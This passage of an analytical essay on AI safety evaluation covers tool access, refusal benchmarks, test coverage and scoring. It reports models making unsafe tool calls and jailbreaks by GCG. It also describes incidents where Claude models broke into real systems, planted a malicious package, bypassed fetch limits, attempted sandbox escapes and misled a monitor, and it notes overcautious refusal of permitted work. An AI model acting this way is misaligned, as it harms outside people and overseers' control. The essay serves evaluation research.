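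System cards rarely compare a model's behavior at different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI reports several of GPT-6 Astra's alignment results at maximum effort. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work around a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. These figures show that Astra behaves better than Sol at maximum effort, but not whether either model behaves better or worse with less reasoning.

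The card does compare two effort levels for awareness of being evaluated. Apollo Research's figure for Astra was 41.1% at one level below maximum effort and 50.6% at maximum. If Astra behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its results at maximum effort could make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

For openly harmful requests, the first part of the reasoning may matter most. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that once a short opening of the reasoning was fixed, the model's decision to refuse or comply usually stayed the same, however the reasoning continued. Fu and colleagues' requests may be different because the model had to connect scattered passages to recognise the harm, which takes more reasoning. Testers could check this on models with public weights, where they can set exact reasoning budgets instead of relying on named effort levels. *When More Thinking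 Hurts* did this by cutting off the reasoning at a chosen length, or by adding "Wait" when the model was about to stop early. The same method could show whether the large improvement between low and medium effort happens gradually or within a few hundred tokens.

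## What changes when a model is given tools?

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out once it has tools. In one experiment on eight models, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, and merely showing the models which tools were available caused part of the fall. A failure can also depend on a combination of tools, permissions and instructions that nobody tested. In 2026, several Claude models given such a combination broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet access.

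### Refusing in words and acting anyway

To use a tool, a model writes a structured call that names a function and its inputs, which the scaffold then runs. Developers mostly train and test refusals on ordinary text, so refusals may not carry over to tool calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts to test this. The prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and about half were harmful. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with five relevant tools, and chat with the same tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. This gave 384 matched sets of harmful prompts for each model.

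A program checked the model's tool calls against 20 rules, such as whether the model had requested protected patient data or entered "skip_approval" in an approval field. The rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so false alarms explain little of the result.

The main measure covers only requests that the model refused in chat. If $R$ is the set of those requests, the gap between words and actions is

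$$\Delta = \frac{\text{number of requests in } R \text{ that led to an unsafe call}}{\text{number of requests in } R}.$$

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap with tools | Gap with tools and pressure | Unsafe calls removed by restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 90% |
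| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 34% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's gap was more than twice Llama's. Pressure added at most 14 points, so most of the gap appeared under ordinary prompts. Command R had the smallest gap, partly because it made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those runs were unsafe.

The system prompt also affected the gap. Safety reminders cut Gemma's gap from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's gap from 25% to 49% and slightly lowered Qwen's. A tester who tried one system prompt with one model would have learned little about the others.

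Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged each model's activations over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and treated the difference as a "refusal direction". A prompt's refusal signal is how far its activations lie along that direction. With tools available, the signal was weaker in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five.

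To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its value for the matching chat prompt. This removed 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. Most of the repaired runs contained no call, and 80–96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

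The experiment does not isolate the effect of tool access, because the wording of the prompts also changed. Only the tool prompts, not the chat prompts, named specific tools.

### Showing a model its tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested these changes separately in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They kept the harmful requests from AgentHarm word for word and altered only the instructions and tools around them. First, they added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools, which had small and inconsistent effects. Next, they made the tools visible but told the model to answer in ordinary English. Finally, they told it to use the tools.

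| Model | Refusals in conversation | Tools visible, told to answer in English | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
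| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Between 23% and 62% of each model's total fall in refusal rate had already happened when the tools became visible. Refusal rates in conversation also predicted poorly how models would compare when told to use tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B both refused about 94% of requests in conversation, but with instructions to use tools, Llama refused 10% and Gemma 67%.

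The scoring method changed when the tools were added, which complicates the comparison. A judge model labelled the replies when there were no tools, but a program checked for calls to the harmful functions once tools were visible. If the program counted every run without such a call as a refusal, it missed any harmful help given in prose, and the true fall in the refusal rate was larger than the measured one.

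A model could refuse less often because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm and goes ahead. To find out which, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each request a harm score, based on the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. They first found that a score derived from conversations still worked when the model had tools, which means the activations still contained information about harm. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the score ranked the harmful one higher 81–95% of the time in conversation and 76–91% with tools, depending on the model.

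They then compared refusal rates at equal harm scores. With tools, a request needed a higher score before the model was more likely than not to refuse it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, and a model refuses above 2 in conversation and above 6 with tools. Given a request that scores 4, it would refuse in conversation but carry out the request with tools. The measured difference was greatest for the lowest-scoring third of harmful requests, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

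With tools, the refusal rate also rose almost in a single step as the harm score increased, while in conversation it varied much less with the score. Two requests with nearly equal scores could therefore get opposite responses when the model had tools. A short list of blatantly harmful prompts would miss this abrupt change, which occurs between prompts rather than between settings.

These results may explain why restoring the signal in Gupta and colleagues' experiment repaired so little. Their "refusal direction" and the harm score measure much the same thing, because both come from comparing harmful with harmless requests. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shifted activations no more along the harm direction than along random directions. The weaker signal may therefore be partly a side effect of a general shift, and restoring it would not undo a rise in the refusal threshold.

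Refusals were also easier to break when the model had tools. The researchers ran up to 40 steps of the GCG attack on requests that each model had refused both with tools and in conversation. The attack broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and 25% of Gemma-4-31B's, but none of either model's refusals in conversation. All eight models in the study have public weights, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the sizes of these effects may differ in the largest commercial models.

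### Matched tasks, permitted and forbidden

Because an agent that never acts would get a perfect safety score, *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents complete work that they are allowed to do. Each task has four versions with the same kind of tools and workflow: an ordinary permitted task, a permitted task that looks risky, a forbidden task that looks routine, and an openly harmful one. For example, deleting customer records might look risky but have written approval, while a routine clean-up might include files that the user has no right to delete. The agent may not learn whether a task is permitted until it has started work.

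The benchmark has 1,000 such sets, or 4,000 tasks, and the researchers ran it on 17 combinations of model and scaffold. The table shows nine of these combinations.

| Model and scaffold | Completed risky-looking permitted tasks | Handled routine-looking forbidden tasks safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
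| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 almost never did anything forbidden, but it failed to complete 71% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Lack of ability is unlikely to be the main reason for such failures, at least in Qwen, because its uncensored version completed 90% of these tasks and its standard version only 37%. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the permitted ones, so a model can be this safe without failing so many permitted tasks. SmolLM3's safety score is less informative, because the model could barely do any of the work.

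Changing the scaffold affected the two models differently. In DeepSeek's own scaffold, DeepSeek V4 Pro's unsafe rate on forbidden tasks fell from 16.4% to 5.7%, but it also completed ten points less of the permitted work. GPT-5.5's unsafe rate stayed near 1% or below in every scaffold. A safety result for a bare model may therefore not hold for a product built on it, and the effect of changing scaffolds on one model does not predict the effect on another.

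Automatic judges rated each run from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for safety, and a score of 2 or more counted as a pass. Human ratings were within one point of the judges' in 91.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 96.7% of safety comparisons. But the difference between a 1 and a 2 is the difference between a fail and a pass, so agreement on which runs passed, which determines the percentages in the table, could be lower.

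### Failures that need a combination

Most tools, like most scaffolds, have no midpoint between them, so testers have to search combinations of tools instead. An agent with ten optional tools has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible tool sets, before the tester varies anything else.

Suppose an agent can be given any set of ten tools, and it leaks private files only if it can read files and send email but has no tool for asking a person's approval. Those conditions fix three of the tools, so the agent is unsafe with $2^7 = 128$ of the 1,024 possible sets. A tester might try no tools, each tool alone and all ten together, but none of these 12 tests would reveal the leak. The first 11 don't combine file access with email, and the last includes the approval tool. Adding a tool can make an agent safer or more dangerous, so the full set is not always the worst case. A covering array can include every on-off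 combination of any three tools in far fewer than 1,024 tests.

Recording only a tool's name leaves out important details of the configuration. "Browser" could mean access to a few saved pages, a simulated internet or the real one.

### Tests that reached the real internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during capture-the-flag tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As is standard in these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released products.

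Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its assigned target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and downloaded and altered user data. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it came across the name of a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to quit, but a faulty setup kept the command from working. It also broke into a third party's system.

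Anthropic had tested its models' cyber abilities and alignment before release, but never with an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no intended solution within its scope. Nobody chose this configuration, and the evaluators' records would have described one without internet access. A larger grid of test settings would not have prevented that mistake, but a short program that tried to contact an outside address before each run could have caught it without involving a model.

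To find out which conditions mattered, Anthropic edited the transcripts at key points and let the models continue from there.

| Model | Edit | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the internet was real | Pursued the PyPI plan about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
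| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Research model | A penalty-free way to end the task, just after it lost its target | Gave up in every replay, within four turns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Accessed the company's site in 67% of replays, against 69% with no edit |
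| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | Accessed the site in 23% of replays, mostly only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never accessed the site |

Mythos 5 barely responded to hints but stopped uploading after one explicit statement. A tester who varied only the strength of the hints could have concluded that evidence made no difference. Opus 4.7 behaved very differently when it lacked permission, but further proof that the company was real had no effect because its reasoning already described the company as real. The research model's behavior depended on whether it had an alternative, similar to the approval tool in the invented example. However, the replays began partway through each transcript, so the models may have been continuing a course of action that they would not have chosen from the start.

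The same model also behaved differently across simulated versions of such situations. Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs of a capture-the-flag scenario, but never tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment around it, in a set of coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 27% of the capture-the-flag runs and tried to escape in 70% of the coding runs. The coding tasks alone would have made Mythos 5.1 look much safer than the capture-the-flag scenario did, and the reverse is true for Sonnet 4.6.

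Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that the company considers significantly less severe. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it had seen someone matching the description nearby.

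Claude also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. An evaluator's notes would have listed that tool as restricted. A model's documented tool access can therefore differ from what it can do with those tools, even when nobody has misconfigured anything.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders during tests, but it also makes the tests less like ordinary use, because many deployed agents use the live web. A simulated web is an imperfect substitute. In every capture-the-flag replay with a severely harmful action, the model correctly reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake.

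### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

The overall failure rate in any collection of runs depends on how often each configuration occurs as well as on how often the model fails there. If $w(x)$ is the share of runs at configuration $x$, then

$$\text{overall failure rate} = \sum_x w(x)\,p(x).$$

The incidents prove that $p(x)$ is above zero for some configurations that nobody had meant to test, but they don't establish how large $p(x)$ or $w(x)$ is.

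In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But the rate should be calculated only from runs that had a working connection and a task the model could not finish inside its environment, and nobody has reported how many of the 141,006 did. The review also missed a batch of transcripts that contained the Opus 4.6 incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe, but it covered so many unrelated tasks that a rate based on its total would be even less informative.

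Automated reviewers can miss cases too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

In the capture-the-flag simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs. Anthropic cautions that this rate is probably higher than a fixed test would give, because another model ran the scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

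A separate test by AISI comes closer to measuring $p(x)$ for one configuration. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, with its cyber safeguards off, and the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. If one run in 100,000 took place under such conditions, a 21% failure rate there would add about 0.0002 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If one run in 100 did, it would add about 0.2 points. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions behind its own simulated failures arise in deployment.

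## How likely is a fixed grid to miss a cliff?

A fixed grid will probably miss a failure region that is narrow compared with the gaps between test points. In the example below, a grid of 640 configurations takes 320,000 runs and still has about a 70% chance of missing an unsafe band of context lengths. Covering arrays can test combinations of settings with far fewer runs, but they don't narrow the gaps between tested values.

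### Bands, gaps and random tests

Suppose that test points lie a distance $h$ apart and that the model fails only in a band of width $w$, which is smaller than $h$. The band avoids both neighbouring test points only if its left edge falls within the first $h - w$ of the gap. If every position is equally likely, the chance of missing the band is

$$\frac{h - w}{h} = 1 - \frac{w}{h}.$$

The hypothetical assistant's unsafe band ran from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. On a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold increase has length 1, its width is $\log_{10}(5/3) \approx 0.22$. The table shows how often evenly spaced lengths from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens would miss a band of this width at an unknown position.

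| Lengths tested | Ratio of each length to the one before | Chance of missing the band |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 78% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 56% |
| 7 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.2% |

Testing ten lengths is practical, but a failure may also require particular values of other settings. If the failure region spans half the grid spacing in each of three settings, the grid hits it with probability $(1/2)^3$ and misses it 87.5% of the time.

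Evaluators could instead choose configurations at random. If the failure region fills a share $v$ of the space, $n$ independent choices all miss it with probability $(1-v)^n$. For a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once, evaluators need 29 tests if it fills 10% of the space, 299 if it fills 1% and 2,995 if it fills 0.1%. These numbers do not depend on the region's shape or on how many settings there are.

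Testing inside the region reveals the failure only if the model fails on that run. If it fails in 30% of runs inside a 1% region, a random run has a 0.3% chance of landing in the region and failing, so evaluators need 998 single runs instead of 299. If the model also fails 1% of the time everywhere else, those 998 runs would produce about three failures inside the region and ten outside it. The evaluators would have to repeat the runs at all 13 configurations where the model failed to find out which ones fail often.

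Repeated runs at one configuration can put an upper limit on its failure rate, $p$. The chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. This is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is the upper 95% confidence limit after $n$ runs without a failure. At that confidence level, it takes 59 failure-free runs to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

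Five hundred safe runs give a limit of 0.6% only if the runs are independent. If they are 100 prompts run five times each, and every prompt always gets the same result, they provide no more information than 100 runs, and the limit is about 3%.

### The cost of a full grid

Suppose the evaluators choose five context lengths, four temperatures, four effort levels and three tools that can each be on or off. The full grid has

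$$5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2^3 = 640$$

configurations. With 100 prompts and five repeats, it takes 320,000 runs. At $10 a run, the average cost of AISI's long cyber runs, that would be $3.2 million. Each further optional tool would double the bill.

If the five lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 1 million tokens, each is about 5.6 times the one before. One of them is about 32,000, so this grid happens to hit the band from 30,000 to 50,000. But it would miss a randomly placed band of the same logarithmic width about 70% of the time. Testing 640 configurations doesn't reduce that chance, because they all share the same five lengths.

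Random configurations use the budget better here. If evaluators draw lengths at random on the logarithmic scale, each length has a 7.4% chance of falling in the band, and the chance that 100 configurations all miss it is 0.05%. If the failure also required code execution, the chance that all 100 miss it would be 2.3%.

For a single setting, even spacing is better than random choice. Ten random lengths between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens would miss the band 31% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ten evenly spaced ones. Evaluators can combine the two approaches by spacing 100 lengths evenly and pairing each with randomly chosen values for the other settings. They would lose one advantage of the full grid, which has many pairs of configurations that differ in only one setting and so show that setting's effect directly.

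### Why a guarantee needs a limit on steepness

No finite set of tests can rule out a cliff by itself. Even if a model never fails at any tested configuration, its failure rate could still reach 100% in a thin strip between two of them. Assuming that the rate is continuous doesn't help, because it could rise and fall smoothly within the strip. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) makes this point about verifying systems with infinitely many states. Finitely many samples can't rule out bad values between them unless the tester knows how fast the function can change.

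The missing assumption is a maximum steepness $L$, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant:

$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le L\,|x - y|.$$

Suppose that two neighbouring test points have failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. Between them, the rate can climb from $p_1$ with slope $L$ at most, and must then come down to $p_2$ no more steeply. Its highest possible value is therefore

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + Lh}{2}.$$

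If the failure rate is 1% at both points and the limit is 5%, the rate stays within the limit between them as long as $Lh$ is no more than 8 percentage points. If the rate can change by at most 30 points per tenfold increase in context length, 13 lengths evenly spaced on a log scale between 1,000 and 1 million tokens are enough. If it can change by 100 points, 39 are needed.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of ways to verify systems from data, describes guarantees that are based on grid samples and depend on the same assumption. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) gives an example from nuclear engineering, where safety authorities may require a certified worst case for a quantity that rises with the nuclear hazard. An engineer may be able to justify a value of $L$ from physics.

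Evaluators of language models have no comparable source for $L$, and their measurements give only a minimum value for it. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio fell from 58% at 16,000 tokens to 40% at 64,000, an average of 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The steepest rate could be far higher if most of the fall happened over a short range.

The softmax formula gives no general limit on how fast compliance can change with temperature either. If a refusal token's logit exceeds a compliance token's by $d$, the probability of compliance rises with temperature at a maximum slope of about $0.44/d$. That is about 0.9 percentage points per 0.01 of temperature when $d = 0.5$, and 44 points when $d = 0.01$. Since $d$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, no single bound $L$ on the slope works for all prompts. An average over many prompts should change more slowly, but by how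 much depends on the prompts.

Adaptive methods have this problem too. A Gaussian process, for instance, replaces the fixed limit with a probabilistic assumption about smoothness, but it can still miss a small, isolated region.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a small set of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or for any $t$ settings. The five context lengths and four temperatures in the 640-configuration example form 20 pairs, so an array that covers all pairs needs at least 20 configurations.

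The table shows an array of that size. Each cell gives one configuration's effort level, followed by letters for the tools that are on (B for browser, C for code execution and E for email).

| Context length | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | low; none | medium; C | high; B, E | max; B, C, E |
| 5,600 | medium; B, E | low; B, C, E | max; none | high; C |
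| 32,000 | high; B, C | max; B | low; C, E | medium; E |
| 178,000 | max; C, E | high; E | medium; B, C | low; B |
| 1 million | low; B, C, E | medium; B | high; C | max; E |

Every effort level appears in every row and every column of the array. Each tool is on at least once and off at least once in every row, in every column and at every effort level. Every pair of tools appears in all four on/off combinations.

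The array is so small because each configuration tests 15 pairs of values, and there are only 146 pairs to cover. It needs 10,000 runs instead of 320,000. It would also catch the hypothetical assistant's interaction, in which failures occur above 40,000 tokens with code execution on, because four of the 20 configurations meet both conditions.

The array does not cover every combination of three values. For example, no configuration in the table has a million tokens, maximum effort and code execution together. Covering every such triple would take at least $5 \times 4 \times 4 = 80$ configurations. The array also uses the same five context lengths as the full grid, so it is just as likely to miss a narrow band between them.

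Some combinations of settings may be impossible, such as when a model accepts a temperature only with reasoning switched off. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore define a covering array over valid combinations only. In their example, a system has 36 configurations, two of them invalid, and nine tests cover every valid pair.

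The savings grow with the number of settings. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) uses covering arrays to study how machine-learning systems become unfair over time. It notes that 12 of the 1,024 possible configurations of ten on-off settings can cover every combination of any two settings. The right 12, such as those in a Plackett–Burman design, can cover every combination of any three. Twelve tests arranged in this way would be certain to include the combination missed in the earlier example of an agent with ten tools, where the leak required file access and email without an approval tool.

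### Do most failures involve only a few settings?

The evidence for covering arrays comes from conventional software. According to Qin and colleagues, studies of fault reports found that two-way testing could detect over 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In the NASA system, a single condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, and one or two conditions were enough for 93%. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the flaws. No failure in any of these studies required more than six conditions. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but warns that testing pairs is not enough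 and that even testing larger combinations cannot guarantee finding every defect.

Studies differ widely on the share of faults that two-way testing can find. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a range of 50% to 97%. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that when researchers inserted faults into train-control software, two-way tests caught 52% of them on average, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests 60%. One possible reason for the lower figures is that fault reports include only failures that somebody noticed, which probably leaves out many that need rare combinations. Inserted faults avoid this bias but may not resemble natural ones.

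It is uncertain whether the rule applies to AI. Kuhn's training slides, *Assured Autonomy* (2021), list as an open research question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only a few factors. The 2004 paper limited its conclusion to systems whose variables have a small set of discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events, and an agent in a long conversation meets neither condition.

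For continuous variables, Kuhn and colleagues suggest dividing the range into classes and assuming that all values in a class behave alike. That assumption is wrong if a class contains a cliff. Conventional software usually fails every time the conditions for a fault are met, but a language model may fail in only a fifth of those runs, so each configuration in the array must be run many times.

### What smaller test suites miss in AI models

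Two studies from 2026 tested how well a limited set of tests represents all combinations, but they varied a model's input instead of its settings. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four small vision-language models 1,500 questions about images. The researchers degraded the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typos, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations of an image change and a question change for every question.

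Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL each answered some questions correctly both without any change and with each of the 40 single changes. When changes were combined, Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one combination on 28.7% of these questions, and Qwen3-VL on 25.8%, although only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the combined tests failed. The failures were concentrated, with about seven failed combinations per affected question.

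Testing the strongest version of every combination still missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed those 25 tests, 14.1% and 11.4% failed at other settings. Many of these failures occurred just below maximum strength.

The next table shows the share of affected questions that 25 combined tests found when Wan and Wang chose the tests in different ways.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
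|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Two-way covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays treated the type and strength of each change as four separate factors. They beat random choice but missed nearly half of the affected questions, because failures often needed a particular combination of all four factors. Results from other models were a better guide, which suggests that evaluators should keep detailed records of where earlier models failed. The study measured wrong answers by small models, so its percentages may not apply to safety failures in large ones.

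Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, found a more encouraging result for averages. They tested five older or smaller models, four for images and one for text, with one or two changes at a time, and trained a surrogate model to predict accuracy under three or four changes. Its error was under 7% for groups of combinations overall, and it saved 60–80% of the computation. In the hardest group, where all three changes were strong, the error reached 10.9 percentage points for one of the models, which would be too large for checking a 5% limit on failures.

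The two studies are compatible because average accuracy can be predictable even when individual failures are not. In M3-Test, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 71.47% on unchanged inputs and 69.38% with one change. With two changes it was 67.28%, close to the 67.35% expected if the second change reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the first. Evaluators could have predicted this average almost exactly without running any combined tests, but they would not have known that more than a quarter of the questions that passed every single-change test could still fail when changes were combined.

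### Is the cliff real?

A grid can also show cliffs that do not exist. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in every configuration, and evaluators run each of the 640 configurations 20 times. By chance, about 78 configurations would show no failures, and about 28 would show a failure rate of 25% or more. If one of each kind were next to each other in the grid, evaluators could easily mistake the difference for a cliff.

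To check whether an apparent cliff is just noise, evaluators can repeat the runs on both sides and compare only the new results, since the original ones were noticed because they were extreme. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failures, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched passing tests changed to failures, so noise explains little of their result. A changed label on a single safety prompt is much weaker evidence of a cliff, since some prompts in *The Instability of Safety* received mixed labels even at temperature 0.

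Evaluators can rule out a change in the judge by having one judge relabel the stored replies from both sides of the cliff without knowing which configuration produced them. They can also check a sample by hand. Wan and Wang re-examined 71 failures and upheld 57. If the setting affects the judge, as context length affected the classifiers in *LongGuard*, the judge should see the reply without the surrounding text.

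An all-or-nothing score can create a cliff even when the labels are right. Researchers have debated whether this effect explains sudden gains in ability as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden gains came mainly from the choice of score.

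Their argument is easiest to see with a task of $k$ steps. If a model gets each step right independently with probability $q$, it gets the whole task right with probability $q^k$. The table uses $k = 10$.

| Success on each step | Average steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

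Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. Accuracy jumped with model size when the whole answer had to be right, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

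Critics object that a smooth score may measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) discusses the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-choice questions whose right answers are evenly distributed, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each option averages 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, but neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Steady improvement of this kind could hide when a model starts to learn the task.

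Some jumps also remain when researchers use a different score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during training.

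Random variation in training is another possible cause. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size could learn a skill or fail to, depending on the random seed. As size increased, the share of successful seeds changed gradually, but results from a single seed could jump. This also happened with continuous scores.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) reports the scoring effect in recent language models. On a task with several fields to fill in, exact-match scores stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly across the models.

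*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before treating a jump as real, including using a continuous score, separating easy cases from hard ones and varying the prompts. A safety evaluator could count how many steps of a harmful task an agent completes, or use a judge's full scale. Fu and colleagues counted only the judge's top score as unsafe, so a small shift from 4 to 5 could look like a large loss of safety.

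Greedy decoding can have the same effect. If a refusal token's lead over a compliance token shrinks from 0.1 to −0.1 as the context grows, the reply at temperature 0 switches from refusal to compliance. At temperature 1, the probability of compliance rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%. If a cliff appears at temperature 0 but not at temperature 1, the model's preferences have probably changed very little. If a change still appears after all these checks, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the gap (bisection) can show how abrupt it is.

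A cliff that comes from an all-or-nothing score can still be dangerous. If an attack works only when all ten steps succeed, improving from 70% to 95% on each step raises its success rate from 2.8% to 59.9%. A graded score that counts completed steps gives evaluators an earlier warning, because at 70% per step the agent already completes seven of the ten on average.

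## How do adaptive sampling and surrogate models find a failure boundary?

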